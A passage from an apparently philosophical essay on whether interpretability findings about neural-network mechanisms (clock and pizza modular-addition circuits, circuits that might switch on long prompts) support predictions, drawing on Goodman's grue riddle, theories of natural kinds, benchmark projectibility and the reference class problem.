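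Their measure compares the activity of networks after a linear transformation. It checks whether networks that use one procedure resemble networks that use another as closely as they resemble each other. The score was high for networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They hope researchers can study a small model in place of a large one when the two are equivalent. However, the measure relies on linear transformations, so the doubts about linear maps apply to it too.

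Even a correct grouping of algorithms may not predict which ones make the same mistakes. Take three of the six procedures and apply them by hand to lists of three numbers, where the right answer is yes only if the list contains 1, 2 and 3:

| Procedure | Result for 1, 4, 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sort from high to low, add 0, 1 and 2 in order, and accept if all the totals are equal | 5, 5, 3 | No |
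| Sort, and accept if odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd | Yes |
| Replace each number with how many others are smaller, and accept if there are no repeats | 0, 1, 2 | Yes |

All three procedures give the right answer on every list of numbers from 1 to 3. On the list 1, 4, 5, the two sorting procedures disagree, and one of them makes the same mistake as the counting procedure. Both sorting procedures sort the list first, but that description is too coarse to predict their answers on numbers outside the range 1 to 3.

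### Predicting from the steps and from the parts

If a new run goes through the same steps as the tested ones, the developer can work out the result before the input arrives, which is an advantage over monitoring the network's activity. The steps may still give a wrong answer, as suppressing repeated names may do in the sentences with two Marys, but a developer who knows the steps can look for such cases in advance.

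The prediction also depends on whether the parts can carry out the steps. Suppose one network adds three numbers from left to right and another adds them from right to left, and no part of either can output a number above 20. Both are always right on small numbers. Given (15, 10, −8), the first network adds 15 and 10 but gets 20 instead of 25, so it outputs 12. The second computes 10 − 8 = 2 and then 15 + 2 = 17, which is the correct sum.

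To predict this error, the developer needs to know both the algorithm and the limit on the network's parts. From the algorithm alone, the developer can tell that large values of *a* + *b* could be a problem for the left-first network, but not that its parts have a limit. Knowing only the limit isn't enough either, because both networks have it and only one fails.

If the developer required the same activity as in testing, the description would exclude (15, 10, −8), but also many large inputs that the network handles correctly. If the developer instead used the algorithm to decide what to check, they would need to check only that *a* + *b* stays within the range seen in testing, regardless of the sizes of *a* and *b*. The input (15, −10, 8) contains equally large numbers, but its intermediate sum is only 5, so the left-first network should handle it correctly.

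## A worked dispute: do networks that add on a clock face use one algorithm or two

The left-first and right-first adders were made-up examples, but researchers have had a similar dispute about real networks. These networks do modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number *p*, and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock *p* is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 one group concluded that networks learn different algorithms for modular addition. In 2025 another group argued that the networks learn only one, partly by describing them at a coarser level of detail.

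### Numbers on a circle

A network represents each number *a* as a list of values. In many trained networks, two coordinates computed from that list give a position on a circle:

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbors on the circle if *k* is 1, while if *k* is 17, each number is 17 places further around than the one before. Networks usually use several circles with different frequencies.

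Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers turn modular addition into rotation around such circles. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), Nanda's network trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs and eventually got all the others right.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers with *p* = 59. In their standard transformer, they found the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, which they call the clock:

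1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle, at angles *wa* and *wb*.
2. Add the angles to get *w*(*a* + *b*). This requires multiplication, because cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. The attention block can supply it.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches the total.

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

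They also trained a transformer whose attention was fixed, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. It learned a different procedure, the pizza:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two positions to get the point halfway between them, inside the circle.
3. Score each answer by the direction of that midpoint from the center.

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and their sum is 4. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8 o'clock, directly opposite 2, and their sum is also 4 (16 − 12). All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons. If *t* is the midpoint's angle, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, which is the same for opposite directions.

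pizza score ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. If *a* and *b* are opposite each other, the midpoint is the center and has no direction. On the clock face this happens with 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and with 2 and 8, which add up to 10.

No two numbers are exactly opposite when *p* is 59, but some come close. With *k* = 1, the factor is 1 when *a* = *b* and about 0.027 when *a* − *b* = 29. In both cases the right answer has the highest score, and the next-best answer is one place away on the circle. The clock's margin between the two answers is 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057, for every pair. The pizza's margin equals the clock's when *a* = *b*, but is only about 0.00015 when the numbers are 29 apart.

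Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and compared its scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 percent. They also proposed two measures for sorting networks automatically:

- **Gradient symmetricity** is the similarity between a score's sensitivity to changes in *a*'s position and its sensitivity to changes in *b*'s. The pizza averages the two positions, so it should score close to 1. The fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the standard one 0.33.
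- **Distance irrelevance** is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to how much it varies overall. It is low if the score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as in the pizza. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. The researchers think some networks may combine the two, using different procedures for different circles.

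### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

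The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59, which is prime, but frequencies can narrow down the candidates in a similar way. Suppose the right answer is 20. On the circle with *k* = 17, the clock formula gives 20 a score of 1 and 27 a score of 0.994, because the two answers differ by 7, and 17 × 7 is 119, which is 1 more than twice 59. The circle with *k* = 3 also gives 20 a score of 1, but it gives 27 a score of −0.62. Adding the scores from both circles therefore separates 20 from 27, which the first circle could hardly distinguish. McCracken and colleagues call this strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

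McCracken and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from individual neurons. Before a first-layer neuron applies its cutoff at zero, its activity is close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. They replaced neurons with fitted waves, using more complicated waves in the later layers of transformers, and the networks remained perfectly accurate across a wide range of training settings. After they renumbered the inputs to give every neuron the same frequency, the neurons in Zhong's clock and pizza networks also looked alike.

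So far, the two groups disagree mostly about which level of detail to use. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can differ greatly in their details. They compare the circuits to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. They use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues use it to mean the steps that process one circle, so both descriptions can be true.

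In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their template at Marr's computational level. That level seems too abstract. If the template specified only what the networks compute, every accurate network would fit it. But it excludes some accurate networks, such as one that looks up every answer in a table, so it describes a procedure, though loosely.

A similar question came up about modular multiplication. Networks use only a few frequencies for addition, but earlier researchers thought they used nearly all of them for multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this apparent difference to the coordinates used to describe the network and says that the algorithms are the same. The name refers to a way of turning multiplication into addition. If the modulus *p* is 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. Since 3² leaves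 2 and 3³ leaves 6, multiplying 2 by 6 amounts to adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, as 12 does. If the numbers are arranged by their exponents, a network can therefore multiply on the same kind of circle it uses for addition.

### Whether trained networks contain clocks

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) say that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice". This claim is about the networks themselves, so choosing a coarser description can't settle it.

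They grouped all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency and examined the shape formed by the group's activity over every pair of inputs. The shape should be a circle if these neurons receive the sum of the angles, and a filled disc if they receive the midpoint. In the standard transformer that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, the shape was a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. The shape in the published pizza network was almost the same.

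To check whether this was typical, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most. In both kinds of transformer, these were usually pairs in which *a* and *b* were equal or close. They compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, a small but statistically significant difference, and 0.17 or more between either of them and a network that receives *a* and *b* as separate inputs.

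This is good evidence that the standard transformer isn't a pure clock, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are equivalent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested Zhong's measures on all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither measure always separated the two kinds of transformer. But the discrepancy was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their own table, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance.

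They also found that some neurons in the standard transformer respond partly to *a* + *b*, as a clock's neurons would, and they describe its attention as a weak way of combining the inputs. This could help explain why the network's scores depended so little on *a* − *b* in Zhong's tests even though its neurons mostly receive midpoints. The remaining variation, less than 1 percent, could matter too, since dimensions with little variation affected the output in Friedman and colleagues' bracket models.

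Standard transformers most plausibly combine a large pizza-like component with a smaller clock-like one, in proportions that vary between networks. If so, Zhong and colleagues were right that the two kinds of network behave differently inside but overstated how sharply the two kinds differ. The coarser template still describes both kinds of network.

### What the verdict changes

Whether we count one algorithm or two makes little difference when predicting answers to held-out pairs. Both formulas give the right answer the highest score on every pair when *p* is 59, and both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted a trigonometric function to networks' behavior on training pairs with *p* = 31. This coarse description alone then gave the right answer for every held-out pair, for networks trained with either of two learning rules.

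The difference matters when the scores are noisy. Take the single circle with *k* = 1 again, and suppose that noise can move any score up or down by as much as 0.001, so two scores can move toward each other by 0.002. The clock's margin is 0.0057 on every pair, so its answers never change. The pizza's margin is below 0.002 when *a* and *b* are at least 23 places apart around the circle, so noise can change its answer on about 24 percent of pairs. A developer who knew only that both networks followed McCracken's template couldn't have predicted this, because the template leaves out the factor that depends on *a* − *b*.

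The type of noise also matters, because noise that changed all the scores for a pair by the same percentage wouldn't affect which answer came first. McCracken and colleagues randomly rescaled the weights of a group of neurons and found that the network's loss stayed stable under moderate changes. But they tested a multilayer perceptron, so the result doesn't show whether clocks withstand noise better than pizzas.

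Removing a frequency gives different results for the two formulas too. Zhong's pizza network relied mainly on circles with *k* = 17, 3 and 44. Suppose that a clock and a pizza both use these three circles and weight them equally. The table gives the margin between the right answer and the next-best one:

| Circles in use | Clock, any pair | Pizza, *a* − *b* = 10 | Pizza, *a* − *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
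| Only *k* = 3 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 | 0.0054 |
| All three | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| All except *k* = 3 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Using three circles instead of one raises the clock's margin almost 200-fold. Removing the *k* = 3 circle then cuts that margin by about two thirds on every pair. In the pizza, the loss depends on the pair. Numbers 10 apart lose less than a third of their margin because they are nearly opposite on the *k* = 3 circle, which therefore contributed little to their scores. Numbers 2 apart lose more than four fifths because that circle contributed heavily to theirs. The right answer still wins in every case, but the pizza's margin is much smaller on some pairs than on others.

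Zhong and colleagues' experiments on real networks show the same contrast. With only one circle left, the pizza network was right on 32.8 percent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of *a* − *b*. The exact formula would have been right on every pair, so the network's imperfections must have been larger than the smallest margins. With its first three circles, the pizza network was right on 91.4 percent of pairs, while the clock network was right on all. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*.

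These figures come from one network of each kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that standard transformers vary widely on Zhong's measures, so a developer shouldn't assume that a network with the standard design will tolerate damage. It would be safer to measure how far that network's scores depend on *a* − *b*. The number of frequencies a network needs also varies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with ordinary backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95 percent of their test accuracy, while networks trained with another rule needed 9.3.

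### A task with only 3,481 inputs

When *p* is 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. A developer can test all of them in a moment, so they don't need to extrapolate to know the intact network's answers. Whether the algorithms are the same matters only if something disturbs the network or the developer wants to apply the result to a different network. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, and for open-ended inputs there may also be no formula for the right answer.

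A language model can use a different method for a similar task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. To find the time five hours after 9 o'clock, a clock or pizza network would compute 2 directly. Llama first computes the ordinary sum, 14, and then converts it to the 12-hour cycle. It computes the sum using circular features with several periods, so "adds using circles" is true of Llama as well as the small networks. But a developer who inferred from that description that Llama adds in a single step would have no reason to check whether it converts 14 to 2 correctly.

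## Which groupings of mechanisms support prediction

A description such as "adds using circles" can be true of several networks and still be a poor basis for predicting what one of them will do. Philosophers call a grouping projectible if its observed members are good evidence about its unobserved ones. Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to say what makes a grouping projectible. Scorzato (2025) reports in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution has won wide acceptance since.

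### Green, grue and a circuit with a switch

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman coined the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that time.

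Nearly everyone would predict green, and Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman's problem arises even for people willing to extend past regularities, because they still have to choose which ones to extend.

A developer can face the same problem with circuits. Suppose all the tested prompts are shorter than 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), and circuit C produced the answer every time. Two hypotheses fit these results:

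- The model runs circuit C.
- The model runs circuit C on prompts under 4,000 tokens and circuit D on longer ones.

An equivalent of "grue" is "C-star", which describes a run that uses C on a prompt under 4,000 tokens or D on a longer one. Every tested run used C on a prompt under 4,000 tokens, so it is both a C run and a C-star run. The next 5,000-token prompt will use C if all runs are C runs, but D if all runs are C-star runs.

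The hypothesis with the switch is much less far-fetched than the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, although it looks contrived. The doubling network has a switch of this kind at 1,000.

### Why more short prompts don't help

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if there is a switch) / P(result if there is no switch)

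On a prompt under 4,000 tokens, both hypotheses predict that C will operate, so the fraction is 1. A developer who starts with odds of 1 to 20 for a switch should keep those odds after a million more short prompts.

Testing the model on one 5,000-token prompt could distinguish these two hypotheses, but no finite set of tests rules out every alternative. Under another hypothesis, the model switches circuits at 6,000 tokens, and under others it switches when the prompt is in Finnish or mentions a particular name.

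Whether the switch makes the hypothesis more complicated, which might be a reason to reject it, depends on the vocabulary we start with. We can call a run "D-star" if it uses D on a prompt under 4,000 tokens or C on a longer one, and "C-star" if it uses C on a prompt under 4,000 tokens or D on a longer one. Someone who grew up with these words would have to describe a model that always runs C as "C-star on prompts under 4,000 tokens and D-star on longer ones". Scorzato points out that any theory can be written simply in this way, by defining a symbol Ξ that combines all its assumptions and writing the theory as Ξ = 0.

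Scorzato's solution is to judge a theory's simplicity together with what people can measure directly. Inventing a symbol then doesn't make a theory simpler if nobody can measure what it stands for precisely enough. This might count against "C-star". But he aims to describe which theories scientists treat as legitimate, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand proof that those theories are likelier to succeed. The developer, however, needs to know whether the prediction is likely to succeed.

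### Goodman's answer: a record of past use

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched and "grue" is not. A term becomes entrenched when people have often used it to make predictions that turned out well.

This favors familiar groupings, but "runs circuit C" isn't familiar. If researchers found C last month, the phrase has barely more of a record than "C-star". The developer could cite the record of a broader claim, such as "circuits found on one kind of prompt also work on others". That record is short, and it is mixed because some of the copying circuits found with common words did much less well on rare ones.

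Entrenchment can also favor the wrong hypothesis, as it would for the doubling network. People have used "doubles" in successful predictions for centuries, but they have no word for doubling up to 1,000 and then adding 1. Goodman could fairly reply that he never promised entrenched terms would always succeed, but that leaves the developer without a reason to trust the prediction for a long prompt.

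### Boyd's answer: properties that a mechanism holds together

The philosopher Richard Boyd looked to nature rather than people's habits for a basis for groupings. He argued that members of a natural kind, a real grouping as opposed to an arbitrary one, share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps them together. He called these groupings homeostatic property clusters. Their members can vary and their boundaries can be fuzzy, which suits biological species. Boyd later allowed that some kinds have no such mechanism, but most people who use his theory rely on the mechanism.

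The mechanism gives us a reason to expect members to share properties that nobody has checked. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) gives an example from insects. Biologists found that a planthopper nymph, a young jumping insect, has tiny gears on its legs that synchronize its jump. We can reasonably expect other nymphs to have gears too, because something so complex is unlikely to be an accident.

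Boyd's theory explains what is wrong with "C-star" as a grouping. If a researcher discovers that C fails when a name is misspelled, other C runs will probably fail that way too, because they use the same heads. The discovery is no guide to the C-star runs that use D. The model could still switch between C on short prompts and D on long ones. That hypothesis relies only on C and D as groupings, and both could be good kinds. Knowing that C runs resemble each other helps the developer only once they know whether the long prompt produces a C run.

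Boyd's theory can't settle that question either. The developer wanted a theory of kinds to determine when two runs share a mechanism, but people have to know which mechanisms are shared before they can use Boyd's theory to identify the kinds. If a backup head performs the function of one of C's heads on long prompts, for example, they must already know whether the mechanism is still the same.

Psychiatrists would have the same difficulty. As Onishi and Serpico explain, the theory implies that psychiatrists should divide schizophrenia into two disorders if two kinds of mechanism underlie it, and merge major and minor depression if one kind underlies both. To do this, they need an objective way to count kinds of mechanism. If Craver is right that convention helps to identify mechanisms, no purely objective way exists.

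### Khalidi's answer: nodes in a causal network

Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts atoms of uranium-238, which share many properties, with atoms of elements whose English names begin with "b", which have little else in common. In a 2018 paper, he explained such clusters of properties by causes in general, without requiring a mechanism in the strict sense. He described a kind as a highly connected node in a network of causes, where the node is a property or set of properties that gives rise to many others. For example, gold's atomic number helps produce its color and melting point, but only under suitable conditions, such as temperature.

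This is more useful to the developer, because a causal network shows which differences between inputs could matter. One rival hypothesis, much like "grue", is that the model runs C until the end of the year and D afterwards. If the weights are fixed and nothing in the input reveals the date, the date cannot affect the computation, so we can dismiss this rival without waiting for the year to end. No similar argument works for prompt length, because a longer prompt changes what the attention heads receive.

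We can even work out one way in which length might matter. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions in the text, in proportion to their exponentiated scores. Suppose the word it needs has an exponentiated score of 1,000 and every other position has a score of 1. With *n* positions, the share that goes to the needed word is:

1,000 / (1,000 + *n* − 1)

The figure is 50 percent at 1,000 positions, 20 percent at 4,000 and 11 percent at 8,000. The signal could become too weak for later heads to use, and another circuit might then determine the answer. This possibility gives the developer a reason to test long prompts, though it doesn't show that the model switches circuits. The developer has no similar reason to test on different days of the week.

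The causal network still doesn't determine when two runs are of the same kind. Onishi and Serpico show that the problems Craver raised for mechanisms arise again for causal networks. Suppose a result requires property A together with either B or C. We can draw "A and either B or C" as one node, or draw "A and B" and "A and C" as two, and the number of kinds depends on which we choose. A head that works with either of two later heads presents the same choice. Onishi and Serpico also cite Benjamin Jantzen's warning that if every causal detail counts, induction from one member of a kind to another becomes trivial, because the members no longer differ in any way that matters.

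Matthew Slater proposed avoiding these problems by leaving causes out. He defines a kind as a stable cluster of properties in which some reliably indicate the rest. Onishi and Serpico object that a stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect its members to share an unknown one. The developer's question is about an unknown property, how the model behaves on long prompts, so leaving out causes removes the most helpful part of the theory.

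### Franklin-Hall's answer: groupings that serve many inquirers

Franklin-Hall, who criticized mechanists for not saying what makes a good part, has also proposed a theory of kinds. She begins with the simple idea that natural kinds are the groupings that best serve our aims. The problem is that three particular ceiling fans and a geranium would then form a natural kind if our only aim were to pick them out.

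In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) therefore counts a grouping as a natural kind only if it serves both actual inquirers and most "neighboring agents", who have somewhat different scientific aims and cognitive abilities. "Neuron" meets this standard because neurons help explain many behaviors in many different animals. Hardly anyone else would have a use for the fans and the geranium. She accepts that this makes kinds depend partly on us, but they don't change whenever someone's interests shift slightly.

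The "C" grouping probably does better than "C-star" by this standard, because people who want to correct a model's errors, compress it or compare it with another model could all use it. But if they have all studied only short prompts, their agreement is not evidence about long ones. If the model does switch at 4,000 tokens, everyone who works with long documents will need to know that.

Franklin-Hall assumes for her argument that some features, such as green, are privileged over contrived ones such as grue, and she sets highly disjunctive features aside. She doesn't claim to solve Goodman's riddle. Her theory can explain why some groupings of ordinary features are better than others, but the developer can't use it to show that C-star is contrived, because the distinction between privileged and contrived features is one of its assumptions.

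### Whether dependence on interests makes a grouping arbitrary

Onishi and Serpico conclude that human interests can't be removed from an account of natural kinds, but they don't think this makes kinds arbitrary. People choose a purpose, and the world determines whether a grouping suits it. Different purposes can therefore justify different groupings, which is pluralism, but this doesn't imply that all groupings suit a given purpose equally well, which would be relativism.

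Onishi and Serpico give the example of a crab that sells in Japan under two names, Echizen and Matsuba, depending on where the boat lands it. The two crabs differ greatly in taste and price, so the distinction is useful to a cook, but they belong to the same species. Onishi and Serpico think that people who call the distinction "not real" mean that it serves a very narrow purpose. Khalidi similarly complains that some philosophers move too quickly from "this category depends on our interests" to "this category is conventional". A category is not less real because it depends on our interest in describing the world accurately.

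This reply lets Boyd's followers avoid the circularity. They can let a purpose determine how similar two mechanisms have to be, then find out whether the resulting grouping supports predictions. If the purpose is to predict which name the model outputs, a run that uses a backup head may count as the same as one that uses the original head. The difference matters to someone who plans to delete the original head. But Boyd's theory then no longer provides the classification independent of human choices that many of its supporters wanted.

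The reply also assumes that we can find out whether a grouping suits its purpose. A developer who wants to predict behavior on long prompts can't learn from short ones whether a grouping will do that.

### Reynolds on one inference at a time

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies Goodman's riddle to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models. If a model does well on a legal benchmark, we could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions when the prompt includes the relevant text, or as recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scores, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law and write a memo with citations. More questions of the same sort may not show which description is right,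 so evaluators have to vary the conditions they suspect matter or sample the kind of case they care about.

For this reason, Reynolds thinks no one should call a benchmark projectible without saying what they want to predict from it. He treats projectibility as a property of a single inference from a particular result to specified new cases under specified conditions. He illustrates this with invented results for a law firm's memo-writing system. The firm wants to be confident that fewer than 3 percent of memos still have a serious defect after a lawyer has reviewed them. One defect in 200 memos about termination clauses supports that claim. Two defects in 200 memos leave it unresolved when irrelevant cases are mixed into the search results, and 18 defects in 200 memos about notice periods refute it for that topic. Averaging the three results would hide these differences, which the firm needs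 to know about.

We can treat "runs circuit C" in the same way. The developer can ask whether C's record on English prompts under 4,000 tokens supports a prediction about English prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, instead of asking whether the grouping is projectible in general.

Reynolds also argues that good evidence for each step of an argument need not be good evidence for the whole. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when the prompt includes the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in a related product's memos. Neither figure covers omissions. If 20 percent of the memos leave out an important case and the lawyers don't check for this, those memos will still be defective after review, even though both figures are correct. Similarly, companies advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew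 on trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues (2025) then measured hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries for tools from two of these companies.

Combining the steps can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and requests. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of defects on average, but the systems with the highest benchmark scores mostly make errors that reviewers miss. The average then overstates how well review works for those systems.

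The extrapolation argument is also a chain. Suppose monitoring shows that C operates on 95 percent of long prompts, and tests on short prompts show that the model is right 98 percent of the time when C operates. Multiplying these gives 93 percent. But the developer needs the accuracy of C on long prompts:

P(right on a long prompt) = P(right if C operates on it) × 0.95 + P(right if C does not) × 0.05

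If weaker attention lowers C's accuracy on long prompts to 60 percent, the first term is 57 percent. Even if the model were right every time C did not operate, its total accuracy would be only 62 percent. The developer could therefore establish that the same mechanism operates on nearly every long prompt and still badly mispredict the model's accuracy.

### Choosing the purpose before seeing the results

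In a later paper on how language models' errors come to be corrected, *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) responds to the objection that groupings depend on interests. He argues that interests select which prediction is at issue but don't make it true. He agrees with Onishi and Serpico on this, and adds that researchers have to declare the target, the task, the changes in conditions and what would count as failure before they see the results. If they could choose the purpose afterwards, no result could count against their account.

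Without that condition, the developer could always save the claim that M supports prediction. If the model fails on long prompts, the developer could say that the claim was only about short ones. If it fails on some short ones, they could describe M in finer detail until the description excludes those too. Reynolds allows people to narrow a claim after a failure but requires them to test the narrower claim on new cases.

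Declaring the claim first also protects against luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 ways of grouping runs, none of which is any good, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test by accident. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A developer who tests several groupings and reports only the one that passed will appear to have found a projectible grouping, even if it passed by chance. Declaring a single grouping before testing brings the chance of a false success back to 5 percent.

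Testing groupings by their predictions answers much of the charge that mechanisms are arbitrary. A developer and a critic may prefer different groupings, but if each states in advance what their grouping predicts, the results can support one and count against the other. If both groupings predict correctly, they don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. Reynolds' argument for this is conceptual, since his legal results are invented and he has not yet shown that his own categories predict how real systems behave. But the argument doesn't depend on those categories, and preregistration in other sciences rests on the same reasoning.

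The choice of purpose can still be self-serving. A developer could declare in advance that the claim covers only prompts under 4,000 tokens, pass every test, and release the model to people who paste in contracts longer than that. The grouping would not be arbitrary, but it would be the wrong one for deciding whether to release the model. The purpose has to come from how people will use the model, and a critic can object to a mismatch before anyone runs a test.

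Declaring the purpose doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either. Reynolds says his approach opens an induction to inspection and revision but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer declares a claim about prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, samples prompts throughout that range and finds that C operates and the answers are right. This is good evidence against a switch at 4,000 tokens that affects most longer prompts. But a switch at 10,000 fits the results as well as no switch does, so the developer has to judge how likely it is from what they know about how length affects the network.

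## Which class of past cases an untested input belongs to

After specifying exactly what a prediction covers, a developer still has to estimate how likely the model is to fail on a new prompt, usually by counting how often it failed on similar prompts. But a new prompt resembles different groups of past prompts in different ways, and those groups may have different failure rates.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the problem of choosing a reference class in 1949. A reference class is the group of past cases whose record we use to estimate how a new case will turn out. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses John Smith, an Englishman aged 50 who has consumption. His chance of living to 61 depends on whether we use the records of Englishmen, of 50-year-olds or of people with consumption.

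Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on his argument to show that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the problem, because we still have to know which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

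Hájek separates two versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical version asks whether a single case has one true probability, and the epistemic version asks which class someone should use. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, it will either succeed or fail on the new prompt, and there is no further probability to discover. The developer therefore faces the epistemic problem of choosing which class of past cases to use when predicting the result.

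### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model passed all 3,000 of its tests, and mechanism M operated in every one. The developer wants an upper bound on the failure rate, *r*. A common choice is the rate at which 3,000 passes in a row would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives an *r* of about 0.1 percent. The developer then looks more closely and finds that M's usual output head wrote the answer in 2,970 tests, while a backup head wrote it in the other 30. The same formula gives a bound for each group:

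| Description of the run | Tests, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| M operates | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| M operates with the usual head | 2,970 | 0.1% |
| M operates with the backup head | 30 | 9.5% |

If the backup head writes the answer on a new prompt, the run fits both the first and last descriptions, so the developer can quote a bound of either 0.1 percent or 9.5 percent.

Both calculations are correct. The backup head was used in 1 percent of the tests, so a failure rate of 9.5 percent in those runs would add only 0.095 percentage points to the overall failure rate on prompts like the tests. But if half of the prompts after release use the backup head, the same failure rate would make the model fail on 4.75 percent of all prompts, nearly 50 times the developer's original bound.

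A developer who relies on the coarse figure therefore assumes either that prompts after release will have the same mix as the test prompts or that the choice of head doesn't affect the failure rate. Evidence that the two heads do the same work supports the second assumption, and so lets the developer count all 3,000 passes as evidence about the backup head.

That evidence has to be strong. After *n* passes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case fails at 1/(*n* + 2), assuming that every failure rate was equally likely before testing. This is 0.033 percent for 3,000 tests and 3.1 percent for 30. A developer who is 90 percent sure that the heads are interchangeable should combine the two:

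0.9 × 0.033% + 0.1 × 3.1% ≈ 0.34%

The result is ten times the pooled estimate, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the remaining 10 percent of doubt.

The developer could avoid relying on interchangeability by testing 1,500 prompts of each kind. If all 3,000 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for a half-and-half mix would be about 0.1 percent, whether or not the heads differ. But the developer would have to know in advance which division matters. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a run define more than a million classes, so 3,000 tests would leave almost all of them untested, and the upper bound for an untested class is 100 percent.

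Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice leaves open how many tests are enough, and it doesn't help when two classes overlap. Suppose the model failed on 1 percent of long prompts and 8 percent of Finnish ones, and nobody has tested a long Finnish prompt. Neither class lies inside the other, so neither counts as narrower, and the two rates are compatible with any failure rate on long Finnish prompts.

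### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

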